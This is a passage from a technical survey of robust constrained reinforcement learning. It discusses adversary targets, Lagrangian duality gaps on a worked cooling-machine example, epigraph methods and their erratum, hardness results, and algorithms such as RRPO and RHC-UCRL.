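A cost adversary gives the guarantee that safety requires. If the agent stays within its cost budget under the disturbance that maximizes cost, it stays within budget under every other disturbance in the set. But the agent also learns to earn its reward under that disturbance, which may be unusually favourable to reward, so it could earn much less under others.

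With a Lagrangian adversary, the guarantee depends on the multiplier. Let $v$ be the lowest Lagrangian that the adversary can reach against a given policy. Every allowed disturbance then leaves the Lagrangian at $v$ or above, and rearranging this gives a limit on the excess cost:

$$J_c(\pi,\nu)-d\;\le\;\frac{J_r(\pi,\nu)-v}{\lambda}\;\le\;\frac{R_{\max}-v}{\lambda}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible discounted reward. A large $\lambda$ allows little excess cost, but a small one can fail to enforce the budget. For the cooling machine with $\lambda=0.5$, the agent's best policy is never to cool. Then $v$ is 1.95 and $R_{\max}$ is 2, so the formula allows a shortfall of 0.1, which is the entire cooling requirement.

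Two adversaries match the definition of the robust constrained MDP, which takes the worst case separately for reward and cost. They require more computation than a single adversary. With one adversary, the program can merge reward and cost into one signal, $r-\lambda c$, and learn from one set of episodes. Two adversaries create two sets of dynamics, so the program has to estimate the reward under one and the cost under the other.

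Several methods attack the reward and the cost separately. Mankowitz and colleagues run a few differently configured simulators for one step from the current state, then take the worst reward and the worst cost separately. Bossens points out that the number of simulators has to stay small, for example four, which limits the range of disturbances. According to Bossens and Nitanda, whose own algorithm uses a single Lagrangian adversary, a 2024 method by Sun and colleagues learns separate worst-case dynamics for the reward and the constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains a "performance" adversary and a "safety" adversary alongside the agent.

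### How the multiplier switches the attack

The cooling machine shows how much it matters what the adversary attacks. Its cooling action fails with probability $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75, and its discounted cooling must be at least 0.1.

A reward adversary sets $p$ to 0.25, making cooling as reliable as possible. This lowers the reward because the machine earns nothing while it cools. Under these dynamics, the agent can meet the requirement by choosing "cool" with a probability of only 0.140. If $p$ is really 0.75, that policy is less safe than one trained without an adversary, achieving cooling of 0.034 instead of 0.051.

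A cost adversary sets $p$ to 0.75, which leads the agent to the robust policy, with a "cool" probability of 0.421.

For the Lagrangian adversary, let $C$ be the discounted cooling. The discounted reward is $2-C$ whatever the value of $p$, and the excess cost is $0.1-C$, so:

$$L=(2-C)-\lambda(0.1-C)=2+(\lambda-1)\,C-0.1\lambda$$

The adversary can affect only $C$, and it minimises $L$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the factor $\lambda-1$ is positive, so the adversary minimises cooling by setting $p$ to 0.75. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the factor is negative, so the adversary maximises cooling by setting $p$ to 0.25. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the choice of $p$ does not affect $L$.

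| Adversary's target | Chosen $p$ | Agent's probability of "cool" | Cooling if $p$ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.50 | 0.211 | 0.051 |
| Reward | 0.25 | 0.140 | 0.034 |
| Cost | 0.75 | 0.421 | 0.100 |
| Lagrangian | 0.25 if $\lambda<1$, 0.75 if $\lambda>1$ | does not settle | varies |
| Reward and cost separately | 0.25 for reward, 0.75 for cost | 0.421 | 0.100 |

The last row gives the solution of the robust constrained problem.

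The switch also distorts the measurement used to update the multiplier. Suppose $\lambda$ is below 1 and the agent chooses "cool" with probability 0.3. The adversary is keeping cooling reliable, so the program measures cooling of 0.202, twice the requirement, and lowers $\lambda$ further. At a $p$ of 0.75, the same policy would reach only 0.072. The multiplier doesn't start to rise until the agent's probability of cooling drops below 0.140. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, the adversary makes cooling unreliable, and $\lambda$ keeps rising until the probability exceeds 0.421. If the adversary always plays its best response, the probability therefore keeps swinging across this range, and the safety of the final policy depends on when training stops.

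In larger problems the switch can be less abrupt, because the adversary can attack the reward in some states and the cost in others. But the multiplier still sets the balance between them, so its starting value matters. Bossens started it at 50 in an inventory task, where the agent could satisfy the constraint from the beginning, and at 1 in two navigation tasks, where the agent first had to learn a route.

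This is consistent with the equivalence between the single-adversary formula and the robust constrained MDP, because the formula has a separate multiplier for each policy, while training uses one slowly changing multiplier for all of them.

Ganguly and colleagues make a similar objection, arguing that a Lagrangian cannot merge the two worst cases into one adversary. They keep a single adversary but change its target to a "rectified" penalty with a fixed, high weight:

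$$J_r(\pi,\nu)-\lambda\max\left(0,\;J_c(\pi,\nu)-d\right)$$

Under this formula the agent gets no credit for staying below its budget. If a policy is safe under every disturbance, the penalty is always zero and the adversary attacks only the reward. If the policy is unsafe, a high enough weight makes the cost the better target. The cooling machine requires cooling of 0.1, but even with a weight of 10 the resulting policy reaches only 0.085 at $p=0.75$. A weight of 100 raises this to 0.098.

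### Results on inventory and navigation tasks

Bossens compared six training methods. Three calculate the worst dynamics directly, one targeting the reward, one the cost and one the Lagrangian. Adversarial RCPG also targets the Lagrangian but uses an adversary that learns gradually. The other two are baselines without an adversary, one with a budget and one without. Bossens trained each method 20 times, then tested the policies under perturbed dynamics.

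In the inventory task, the agent orders stock to sell at a profit, and the cost counts items ordered above a purchasing limit. The tests use nine different distributions of customer demand. In the navigation tasks, the agent crosses a grid of 25 squares to reach a goal:

- Navigation 1 has six grey squares that cost 1 per visit, a budget of 3 and up to 200 steps. Test 1A varies the probability that a move succeeds. Test 1B fixes it at 0.8 and makes a varying number of moves end in the wrong place.
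- Navigation 2 has seven grey squares that cost 0.1, four red ones that cost 1, a budget of 0.4 and up to 100 steps. Test 2A again varies the probability of success. In test 2B, half of the moves fail, and each failure sends the agent in a particularly harmful direction.

The score is the "penalised return", which is the total reward minus 500 times any excess cost. These are the averages with their standard errors, with the best score for each test in bold:

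| Target | Inventory | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian (learned adversary) | −3,058.6 ± 1,341.6 | **−76.7 ± 20.2** | **−71.9 ± 18.9** | −48.1 ± 9.7 | −1,437.2 ± 107.4 |
| Lagrangian (calculated) | **31.8 ± 26.3** | −190.5 ± 9.2 | −273.9 ± 81.7 | −316.8 ± 282.0 | −1,451.0 ± 221.9 |
| Reward (calculated) | −3,843.1 ± 1,567.9 | −4,825.8 ± 4,537.9 | −4,751.3 ± 3,965.5 | −275.7 ± 224.0 | −1,825.0 ± 391.8 |
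| Cost (calculated) | −7,812.0 ± 2,148.4 | −200.0 ± 0.0 | −735.3 ± 312.2 | **−30.6 ± 8.1** | **−1,259.3 ± 101.2** |
| No adversary, with budget | −3,977.0 ± 1,243.6 | −133.6 ± 20.2 | −123.5 ± 18.7 | −259.1 ± 218.3 | −1,681.6 ± 421.2 |
| No adversary, no budget | −28,092.3 ± 913.1 | −9,443.7 ± 6,307.1 | −8,686.0 ± 5,718.3 | −512.4 ± 299.0 | −2,395.5 ± 546.5 |

The three calculated versions differ only in their target, so they give the fairest comparison of targets. Among these, attacking the Lagrangian did best in three tests, attacking the cost in two and attacking the reward in none. The learned adversary came first or second in all five tests, but its advantage over the calculated Lagrangian version comes from gradual training, since both have the same target.

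In test 1A, all three calculated versions failed to find a route to the goal. The cost version scored exactly −200 with no variation, which is what an agent would get by losing one point per step for the full 200 steps without ever exceeding its budget. According to Bossens, these agents learned to avoid the grey squares without getting closer to the goal. Starting with the worst dynamics gave them little chance to discover a successful route.

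This also explains why the constrained baseline without an adversary came second in both 1A and 1B. Finding the goal was harder than staying within the budget, and the baseline trained under ordinary dynamics, where it could learn to reach the goal. The penalty was 500 per unit of excess cost, so its scores of −133.6 and −123.5 can include only small violations. Its routes must therefore have kept the cost low even when moves went wrong.

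The reward version scored −4,825.8, with a standard error nearly as large. Nineteen runs with scores near −290 and one near −91,000 would produce these figures. An agent that stood on a grey square for almost the whole episode could score near −91,000. The result suggests that reward-only training can occasionally fail catastrophically, but it is weak evidence about a typical run.

The ranking of the adversaries changed in Navigation 2, where the smaller uncertainty set made training smoother. Bossens explains that this task favoured attacking the cost because avoiding the cost was harder than eventually reaching the goal. The cost adversary leads the learned Lagrangian adversary by only 1.4 standard errors of the difference in Navigation 2A and 1.2 in 2B.

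All six methods exceeded the budget by a wide margin in 2B, and no choice of target could have prevented this. Even a cost adversary's guarantee covers only disturbances inside the uncertainty set, and this test was far outside it. The agents trained with a nominal model in which moves always succeeded, and the uncertainty radius was at most 0.085. A test in which half the moves fail is at a distance of 1.0 from that model, about twelve times the largest radius.

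The inventory task is the only one in which the calculated Lagrangian beat the learned adversary. Bossens's explanation is that sudden changes in the estimated worst case matter less here, because the agent can get from any stock level to any other and demand at each step is independent of the past. The cost version did badly, perhaps because the agent's orders determine most of the cost. Demand affects the cost only through the stock level, on which the purchasing limit depends, so a cost adversary can do little to raise it.

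These experiments suggest that the Lagrangian is a better target than the reward, but they don't show whether it is better than the cost. The score also favours the Lagrangian methods because, like the Lagrangian, it is a weighted combination of reward and excess cost. Bossens did not test separate adversaries for reward and cost.

### Attacks that raise the reward

An adversary can also put the cost budget at risk by increasing the agent's reward. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studied adversaries that falsify the agent's observations within a small limit. One maximises the cost and another maximises the reward.

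A short proof shows why an adversary might raise the agent's reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that keeps the budget, and suppose that false observations make the agent earn more than $\pi^*$ normally does. The agent is now behaving as if it had a different policy. That policy must exceed the budget, because otherwise it would be better than $\pi^*$, which contradicts the definition of $\pi^*$. Liu and colleagues call such policies "tempting" because they offer more reward but are unsafe.

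They attacked trained agents in six simulated tasks, in which a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" had to run between two boundaries or travel in a circle. Without an attack, the car in the running task earned a reward of 561 with a cost of 0.16. Under the reward-raising attack, it earned 625 with a cost of 184, almost the same cost as under the cost-raising attack. An operator who monitored only the reward would have thought the car was doing better than usual.

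The reward-raising attack produced clearly higher costs than the cost-raising one in three of the six tasks. This can't happen if both attacks are exact, since no attack can produce a higher cost than the one that maximises it. In practice, both are approximate because they follow the gradients of learned critics. A safe agent rarely incurs costs, so its cost critic may have learned less than its reward critic about which states are dangerous. The reward-raising attack did not always raise the reward. In the circle task, the car's reward fell from 447 to 296 while its cost rose from 1.3 to 89, a violation that the proof does not explain.

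Liu and colleagues also tested an existing attack that changes the agent's actions as much as possible. It lowered the reward effectively but often failed to raise the cost, and on the car's circle task it caused fewer violations than random noise. They reason that an agent doing badly at its task may stay away from dangerous areas. A similar problem could affect any adversary that attacks the reward, including one that controls the dynamics.

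Training against either of the new attacks made the agents much safer. In the car's running task, the cost under attack fell to 0.04 or less, while the reward without an attack dropped by about a tenth. In the circle task, the reward without an attack dropped by about 40%. Only the cost-raising attack comes with a guarantee that the agent will stay within budget, and only if the attack is exact. If an agent stays within budget under the strongest reward-raising attack, no other attack of the same size can push it over budget while raising its reward, but a disturbance that lowers the reward still could. In the circle task, however, the agent trained against the reward-raising attack was safer overall. Its costs were 2.2 under the cost-raising attack and 1.7 under the reward-raising attack, compared with 1.4 and 9.0 for the agent trained against the cost-raising attack.

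*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the reward-raising attack to teams by falsifying the observations of only some members. It gives a more intuitive reason for the danger: the most rewarding actions may lie close to the safety boundary.

The proof does not extend to adversaries that control the dynamics. False observations change which actions the agent takes, but each action still has its usual effect, so the result is equivalent to some policy in the original MDP. The same is true of corrupted actions if the agent could have chosen them itself. But if the dynamics change, the reward may rise because the task has become easier. In the grid problem of Ma and colleagues, where moves can slip sideways, an adversary trained to raise the reward would stop the slips, and the agent would then reach its target faster and hit fewer obstacles.

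For the cooling machine, however, a reward-raising adversary would set $p$ to 0.75, just as a cost adversary does. Slipping lowers the reward and raises the cost, so an adversary that only lowers the reward will still expose the agent to the dangerous conditions. But unreliable cooling raises both, so an adversary that lowers the reward will steer training away from the conditions in which the machine overheats.

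## When does the Lagrange multiplier method give the wrong policy?

The Lagrange multiplier is the weight on cost in the agent's objective, and training adjusts it until the policy just stays within its cost limit. This works only if the right policy is optimal for the agent at some weight. An ordinary constrained MDP has such a weight whenever some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, but a robust constrained MDP may have none. The method can then fail even with a perfect adversary and exact gradients.

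### Why a price is enough when the dynamics are fixed

The standard argument describes a policy by how it spends its time. Its visitation distribution gives the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ choosing action $a$:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

The discounted reward is the sum of $d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, divided by $1-\gamma$. The discounted cost has the same form, so both are linear in the visitation distribution $d^\pi$. The visitation distributions of all policies form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two policies' distributions is itself the distribution of some policy.

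A constrained MDP is therefore a linear program. If some policy keeps the budget with room to spare (Slater's condition), the problem has strong duality:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;L(\pi,\lambda)=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;L(\pi,\lambda)$$

On the left, the multiplier is chosen in response to the policy, which gives the true constrained optimum. On the right, the multiplier is set first and the agent responds to it, as in training. The right side is never lower than the left, and the duality gap is the difference between them.

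For the cooling machine with its failure probability fixed at 0.5, discounted reward and discounted cooling always add up to 2, so a plot of one against the other is a straight line. At $\lambda=1$, every policy has the same Lagrangian value of 1.9, which is also the true optimum. The right policy therefore maximizes the Lagrangian, but it can't be identified this way because every other policy does too.

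Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this argument can fail in a robust MDP. Each policy has its own worst-case dynamics, so a blend of two worst-case visitation distributions may not belong to any policy. They constructed a robust MDP in which this happens. Reward and cost can also have different worst-case dynamics, in which case they no longer combine into a single reward $r-\lambda c$. The usual proof of strong duality therefore does not carry over, but this does not show that a gap exists. Three years later, Ma and colleagues gave an example with a gap, the cooling machine.

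### The gap in the cooling machine

A robust policy has to meet its requirement when cooling is least reliable ($p=0.75$), while its guaranteed reward is what it earns when cooling is most reliable ($p=0.25$). Let $C$ be the guaranteed cooling and $R$ the guaranteed reward. Combining the two formulas gives:

$$R=\frac{2-C}{1+C}$$

This curve lies below the straight line between its ends. The first bit of guaranteed cooling reduces reward by 3 units per unit of cooling, but the rate falls to about 2 by the time the agent always cools. If the multiplier is high enough to make some cooling worthwhile, more cooling is even more worthwhile, so the agent goes to one extreme or the other.

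| Probability of "cool" | Guaranteed cooling | Guaranteed reward | Lagrangian at $\lambda=2.455$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never) | 0 | 2.000 | 1.755 |
| 0.421 (robust optimum) | 0.100 | 1.727 | 1.727 |
| 1 (always) | 0.222 | 1.455 | 1.755 |

The true robust optimum is 1.727. With separate adversaries for reward and cost, the lowest value that any multiplier can give is 1.755, at $\lambda=2.455$. This is the height of the straight line between the two extremes at the required cooling of 0.1. The gap is only 0.027, but the policies are far from right. No multiplier makes 0.421 the agent's best choice. "Never cool" violates the requirement, while "always cool" provides more than twice the required cooling and loses 16% of the reward.

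In training, this would appear as a cycle. Suppose the agent starts by never cooling and, at each value of $\lambda$, follows the gradient until it stops improving. As the multiplier rises, the agent stays at "never cool" until $\lambda$ passes 3, because until then a small step towards cooling lowers the Lagrangian. It then moves all the way to "always cool" and stays there until $\lambda$ falls to about 2.0, when it returns to "never cool". It spends about 45% of the time at "always cool" and 55% at "never cool". The average over training meets the requirement exactly, but the final policy is one of the two extremes.

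### Choosing the multiplier before or after the policy

A single adversary that attacks the Lagrangian makes the gap larger, but only if the multiplier is chosen before the agent's policy. Suppose instead that the agent first fixes a cooling probability of 0.421, and the adversary's $p$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ are then chosen together to minimise the Lagrangian. At $p=0.75$, cooling exactly meets the requirement and the Lagrangian is 1.900 for any $\lambda$. The minimum is 1.727, at $p=0.25$ and $\lambda=0$. If the agent had fixed a lower probability, setting $p=0.75$ and raising $\lambda$ would lower the Lagrangian without limit. The agent's best policy is therefore the right one, and one adversary is enough when the policy is chosen first.

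If the multiplier is chosen first, the adversary has to use the same $p$ against both the reward and the cooling. At $\lambda=1$, the value is 1.900 for every policy and every $p$. Any other multiplier lets the agent get a higher value. With $\lambda=0.5$ it can reach 1.950 by never cooling, and with $\lambda=2$ it can reach 2.022 by always cooling.

| Order of choices | Adversaries | Multiplier | Value |
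|---|---|---|---|
| Policy first | One or two | Depends on the policy | 1.727 |
| Multiplier first | Two | 2.455 | 1.755 |
| Multiplier first | One | 1 | 1.900 |

The gap with one adversary is 0.173, more than six times the gap with two. 1.900 is also what an agent could earn if it knew $p$ and adjusted its policy to it. The robust optimum is lower because the real agent has to commit to a policy without knowing $p$.

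Ma and colleagues note that a gap does not rule out convergence to the right policy, and the algorithm of Wang and colleagues shows how this could happen. It follows the true gradients of the worst-case reward and the worst-case constraint, and adds a small, shrinking penalty on the multiplier. It also caps the multiplier at $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, where $\zeta$ is the slack in Slater's condition. For the cooling machine, this cap is about 33.

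They prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where neither gradient update changes anything, and that the resulting policy satisfies its constraint. The cooling machine has only one such point, the robust policy with $\lambda=2.479$. Plain gradient updates drift away from it, because at that multiplier the robust policy has the lowest Lagrangian value of all policies. The penalty on the multiplier can keep training at this point if the multiplier is updated fast enough relative to the policy. In effect, the multiplier is then chosen in response to the policy, and this order of choices has no gap. In larger problems, however, a stationary point can be far from the best policy.

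### When the gradients cancel

The multiplier method can fail on a robust problem even when there is no duality gap. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) showed in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that an agent can get stuck while optimising its policy for a fixed multiplier. Their example has two possible dynamics and two actions, and treats both the objective and the constraint as costs to keep low. One of the dynamics is the worst case for the objective, and the other is the worst case for the constraint.

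One policy in the example always takes the second action. Switching to the first action would lower the objective cost in one worst case and raise the constraint cost in the other. In every state, the two gradients add up to the same number for both actions. Since the action probabilities must sum to 1, this gradient leaves them unchanged. Yet always taking the first action would give a better Lagrangian value. A slight change to the example makes the worse policy a strict local optimum, so gradient updates move nearby policies toward it.

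They prove that such traps exist for every discount factor, even when the multiplier has its optimal value. The loss can be at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 1.7, while the highest possible total cost is 10.

The cooling machine has the same trap for multipliers between about 2.0 and 3. At $\lambda=2.9$, "always cool" has a Lagrangian value of 1.809 and "never cool" only 1.710, but an agent that starts with "never cool" stays with it. This can't happen in the same way under fixed dynamics, because the weighted reward and cost combine into a single reward for an ordinary MDP. Policy gradient methods can solve that MDP if every state has some probability of being the starting state in training.

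### The epigraph form and its erratum

To avoid adding conflicting gradients, Kitamura and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a target for the reward. In the notation used here, they look for the highest target $y$ that some policy can reach while keeping its budget:

$$\max\,y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_\pi\,\max\left\{\,y-\min_{P}J_r(\pi,P),\;\;\max_{P}J_c(\pi,P)-d\,\right\}\le 0$$

The inner maximum is the larger of the reward shortfall and the excess cost. This is the epigraph form, a standard reformulation in constrained optimization. It has no duality gap because it directly tests whether a policy meets both the reward target and the cost limit.

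The algorithm searches for $y$ by repeatedly halving an interval. For the cooling machine, it starts with the range 0 to 2 and tries targets of 1 and then 1.5, which are both achievable. A target of 1.75 fails because the agent could guarantee cooling of only 0.091, so the next target is 1.625. After ten halvings, the remaining interval is about 0.002 wide and contains the true optimum of 1.727. For each target, an inner loop improves the policy by following, at each step, the gradient of whichever shortfall is larger. This works on the cooling machine because more cooling always reduces one shortfall and increases the other, so the inner loop has no false optimum to get stuck in.

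Kitamura and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated problems with five constraints and averaged the results over ten runs. It quickly found policies that satisfied all the constraints with a low objective cost. The multiplier method failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraints in one of the two robust settings, and averaging its policies over training failed to do so in the other.

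The original paper also claimed that the algorithm would always find a near-optimal policy, with the number of worst-case evaluations growing roughly as $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. An erratum has since withdrawn this result. The proof had assumed that the inner loop could not get stuck, and one step replaced a set of gradients with all their weighted averages, which is not valid in general. If the only available slopes are −1 and 1, each gives a clear direction for improvement, but their average is 0 and gives none. When the reward shortfall and the excess cost are equal, the relevant gradients include such averages, so the conflict that the method was meant to avoid can return.

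Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, gave a counterexample that doesn't need a budget. It has three states, two actions, two possible deterministic dynamics and a discount factor of 0.9. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. But any small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so gradient updates that start there remain within three step sizes of it. The withdrawn theorem covered unconstrained problems as a special case, so this example refutes it.

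### When no efficient algorithm exists

The same paper proves that some of these problems are NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proofs encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, as a robust MDP. They apply to two kinds of problem, with costs between 0 and 1 per step:

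- **Linked dynamics, one cost.** The adversary chooses from a finite list of complete models, each of which fixes the dynamics in every state. Finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is NP-hard for any fixed discount factor and any $\varepsilon$ below $\gamma^3/(2(1-\gamma))$.
- **Separate dynamics, several costs.** The adversary chooses from a finite list separately for each state and action, and the policy's score is its highest worst-case cost. Finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is NP-hard for any $\varepsilon$ below $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$. With the same kind of uncertainty set, it is also NP-hard to decide whether any policy keeps several robust budgets at once.

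At a discount factor of 0.9, the limits on $\varepsilon$ are about 3.6 and 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 10, so even rough solutions can be hard to find. Only the search for a policy is hard, because a computer can quickly calculate the exact worst case for any given policy in these problems.

If there is a single budget and the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, checking feasibility only requires minimising one worst-case cost. This is an ordinary robust MDP, which dynamic programming can solve efficiently, so the feasibility result does not apply. Finding the best reward under that budget is a different problem because it involves two objectives. The theorem doesn't establish that this problem is hard, because it allows any number of costs. NP-hardness also concerns the most difficult instances, so it is consistent with the epigraph method's good results on random ones.

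Kitamura and colleagues identify two conditions under which following the worst-case gradient does lead to the optimum, if training can start in every state. One is that each policy has only one set of worst-case dynamics. The other is that, among a policy's worst cases, a single one gives the highest future cost for every state and action, so the same change improves the policy in all of them.

An ordinary constrained MDP meets the uniqueness condition because its dynamics are fixed and only the costs differ, so the epigraph method still has a guarantee there. When the dynamics are uncertain, the reward shortfall and the excess cost can tie even though their worst cases differ, and neither condition is guaranteed to hold. A penalty that keeps the adversary close to the nominal model can give each objective a unique worst case, but it doesn't prevent such ties.

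### Correcting one violation at a time

Ma and colleagues also dropped the multiplier. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), evaluates the worst-case reward and each worst-case constraint separately, then takes one of three steps:

1. If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a tolerance $\delta$, the algorithm improves that constraint and ignores the reward.
2. If the policy keeps every constraint but its reward is more than $\delta$ below the current target, the algorithm improves the reward.
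3. If the policy passes both checks, the algorithm saves it and makes its reward the new target.

As printed, these rules never change a policy that passes both checks, so training would stop at the first such policy. A working version presumably also improves the reward at that point, as the older algorithm CRPO does. On the cooling machine, it would raise the cooling probability when guaranteed cooling is too low and lower it otherwise. This would keep the probability close to 0.421, which no fixed multiplier can do.

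The convergence theorem assumes that the worst-case evaluations are accurate and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, even under its worst dynamics. After $T$ iterations, the expected loss of reward is then at most:

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)+O(c)$$

Here $c$ is the size of the uncertainty set, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that two of its models assign to the same event after the same state and action. It is 0.5 for the cooling machine, out of a maximum of 1. More training does not reduce this part of the error. The tolerance $\delta$ contains a similar term, so the bound on constraint violations also loosens as the set grows.

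The first version of the paper left out the dependence on $c$. Ma and colleagues corrected the error after a public discussion on OpenReview, and acknowledge that an algorithm trained only on the nominal model should have a bound of the same form. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that RRPO is safer than an algorithm that ignores the uncertainty. The guarantee is useful when the uncertainty set is small, but the nominal policy is also nearly safe in that case.

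The case for RRPO rests more on its experiments. Besides the grid and the car on a hill, Ma and colleagues trained a simulated half-cheetah to run fast with a limit on its energy use. A robust method without a constraint earned the most reward but exceeded the limit. RRPO earned more than a robust multiplier method, which also took the limit into account. They also compared RRPO with a robust version of CRPO, which outputs a randomly chosen policy from its training history. The reward of RRPO's output varied much less because RRPO keeps its best policy.

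### A fixed penalty with one adversary

Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm, RHC-UCRL (Robust Hallucinated Constrained Upper-Confidence RL), combines a learned model of the dynamics with their rectified penalty, which puts a fixed weight on violations only. The model predicts the next state from the current state, the agent's action and the adversary's action. It also estimates its uncertainty, which gives a band of plausible dynamics around each prediction.

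Before each episode, the algorithm chooses the agent's policy under the most favourable dynamics in this band, so that the agent tries promising behaviour it has little data on. It chooses the adversary's policy under the least favourable dynamics. The two then act together in the real environment, and the new data narrow the band. "Hallucinated" refers to these plausible but unobserved transitions.

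Ganguly and colleagues argue that the rectified penalty separates the attack on the reward from the attack on the constraint. This separation is complete only for policies that are safe under every disturbance. If a policy is slightly unsafe, the adversary has to choose between the disturbance that lowers the reward most and one that makes the policy violate the constraint, and the second may leave the agent with a higher reward than the first.

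In the cooling machine, a policy close to the robust optimum earns about 1.900 at $p=0.75$ and 1.727 at $p=0.25$, so the adversary gains from exposing a violation only when the penalty exceeds the difference of 0.173. The agent can therefore fall short of the required cooling by about $0.17/\lambda$ without making its worst case worse, and no finite weight $\lambda$ eliminates this shortfall. With separate adversaries, a weight of at least 2.73 eliminates it. The rectified penalty fixes the problem of choosing the multiplier too early, but the single adversary still combines the two attacks.

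The theory accounts for this by raising the weight $\lambda$. One lemma limits the violation to a constant divided by $\lambda$, and the main theorem sets $\lambda=T^\kappa$ for $T$ episodes, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2. The theorem bounds both the total violation and the regret, which is the total worst-case reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy.

A higher penalty weight tightens the bound on violations but loosens the bound on regret. If we ignore how hard the model is to learn, the regret bound grows as $T^{1/2+\kappa}$ and the violation that the penalty allows grows as $T^{1-\kappa}$. Both per-episode averages go to zero, but slowly. At the best compromise, $\kappa=1/4$, halving them takes sixteen times as many episodes.

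The bounds also contain a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $C$ measures how quickly small differences between states can grow. With $C=2$ and $H=100$, this factor is about $10^{30}$, so the theorem is of little use for predicting how long training takes.

The theorem is also limited because it counts violations only against the adversary the agent faced. Suppose the cooling machine's policy is slightly unsafe and the adversary chooses $p=0.25$ to lower the reward. The machine cools more than enough, so the recorded violation is zero, even though the same policy would fail at $p=0.75$.

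The experiments used two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent balanced a pole on a cart while the adversary disturbed their velocities, and the cost was the cart's distance from the centre. RHC-UCRL came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept the cost below its limit of 30. RH-UCRL, an older version without a cost limit, earned slightly less reward, and its cost stayed above 30 after about 1,000 episodes. In Pendulum, the agent incurred a cost whenever the pendulum dropped below a certain height. RH-UCRL earned more reward but remained unsafe, while RHC-UCRL stayed within its limit.

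These tests support the use of a budget, but they don't isolate the effect of the rectified penalty, because the only baseline had no constraint. Ganguly and colleagues did not compare RHC-UCRL with a multiplier method, RRPO or a version with separate adversaries. They set the penalty weight by hand, at 30 for CartPole and 50 for Pendulum.

### Drawing a policy for each episode

Another way to remove the gap is to let the agent randomize over whole policies. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the agent draws a deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the end. The mixture's guaranteed reward and cooling are weighted averages of its members' guarantees, so the problem becomes linear again, and strong duality holds under Slater's condition.

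The cooling machine has only two deterministic policies, "never cool" and "always cool". An agent that picks one at the start of each episode, choosing "always cool" 45% of the time, guarantees average cooling of 0.1 and a reward of 1.755, exactly the value that the multiplier method finds with two adversaries. An agent that randomises afresh at each step can get at most 1.727. The two kinds of randomisation are equally good under fixed dynamics, but not when the dynamics are uncertain.

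The drawback is that the machine never cools in the other 55% of episodes. This may be acceptable for a fleet of machines that share a budget, or one that restarts often, but it makes little sense for a single machine that has to run for years. Ma and colleagues object that the change redefines the problem, since a standard constrained MDP lets the agent randomise its actions at each step.

Zhang and colleagues find the mixture by repeatedly computing the agent's best policy for the current multiplier, then updating the multiplier with an online learning algorithm. The final mixture consists of all the policies from training, because they cycle between extremes and their average over the cycle is the solution.

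Computing the best policy for each multiplier is the difficult part. In an ordinary MDP, dynamic programming can choose the best action in each state by looking one step ahead. Zhang and colleagues prove that this approach cannot work in general when the reward and constraints have separate worst cases. In that case, no update rule can both converge to the correct value of every policy and let the agent choose each action from the current value estimates alone.

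They solve the problem for one type of uncertainty, R-contamination, where at each step the adversary can, with a small probability $\beta$, choose any next state. They also assume a "fail state", such as a crashed car, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no reward and nothing towards the minimums its constraints require. A jump to the fail state is then always the most harmful disturbance for the reward and for every constraint, whatever the agent's policy. This removes the mismatch that caused the gap. The robust problem becomes an ordinary constrained MDP with discount factor $\gamma(1-\beta)$ instead of $\gamma$.

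They tested this on a simulated racing car with constraints against driving too slowly and too close to the edge of the track. They trained agents with discount factors of 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90, where the last two correspond to a $\beta$ of about 0.03 and 0.05. They then changed the car's engine power, inertia, braking and steering. Agents trained with the smaller discount factors satisfied the constraints under more of these changes, and also earned more reward under some of the steering changes.

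## What changes when the adversary corrupts actions or breaks actuators?

The action-robust MDPs of Tessler and colleagues come in two versions. In both, the designer sets only the adversary's strength $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. If the agent chooses action $a$ and the adversary chooses $b$, the robot executes one of the following:

$$\text{random replacement:}\quad a^{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{with probability }1-\alpha\\ b & \text{with probability }\alpha\end{cases}$$

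$$\text{blending:}\quad a^{\text{exec}}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b$$

Tessler and colleagues compare randomly replacing actions to abrupt events, such as someone pushing the robot. They compare blending actions to a constant opposing force, such as extra weight.

### The uncertainty set behind each adversary

Both are robust MDPs in which the uncertainty set follows from $\alpha$. Random replacement mixes the nominal dynamics of two actions:

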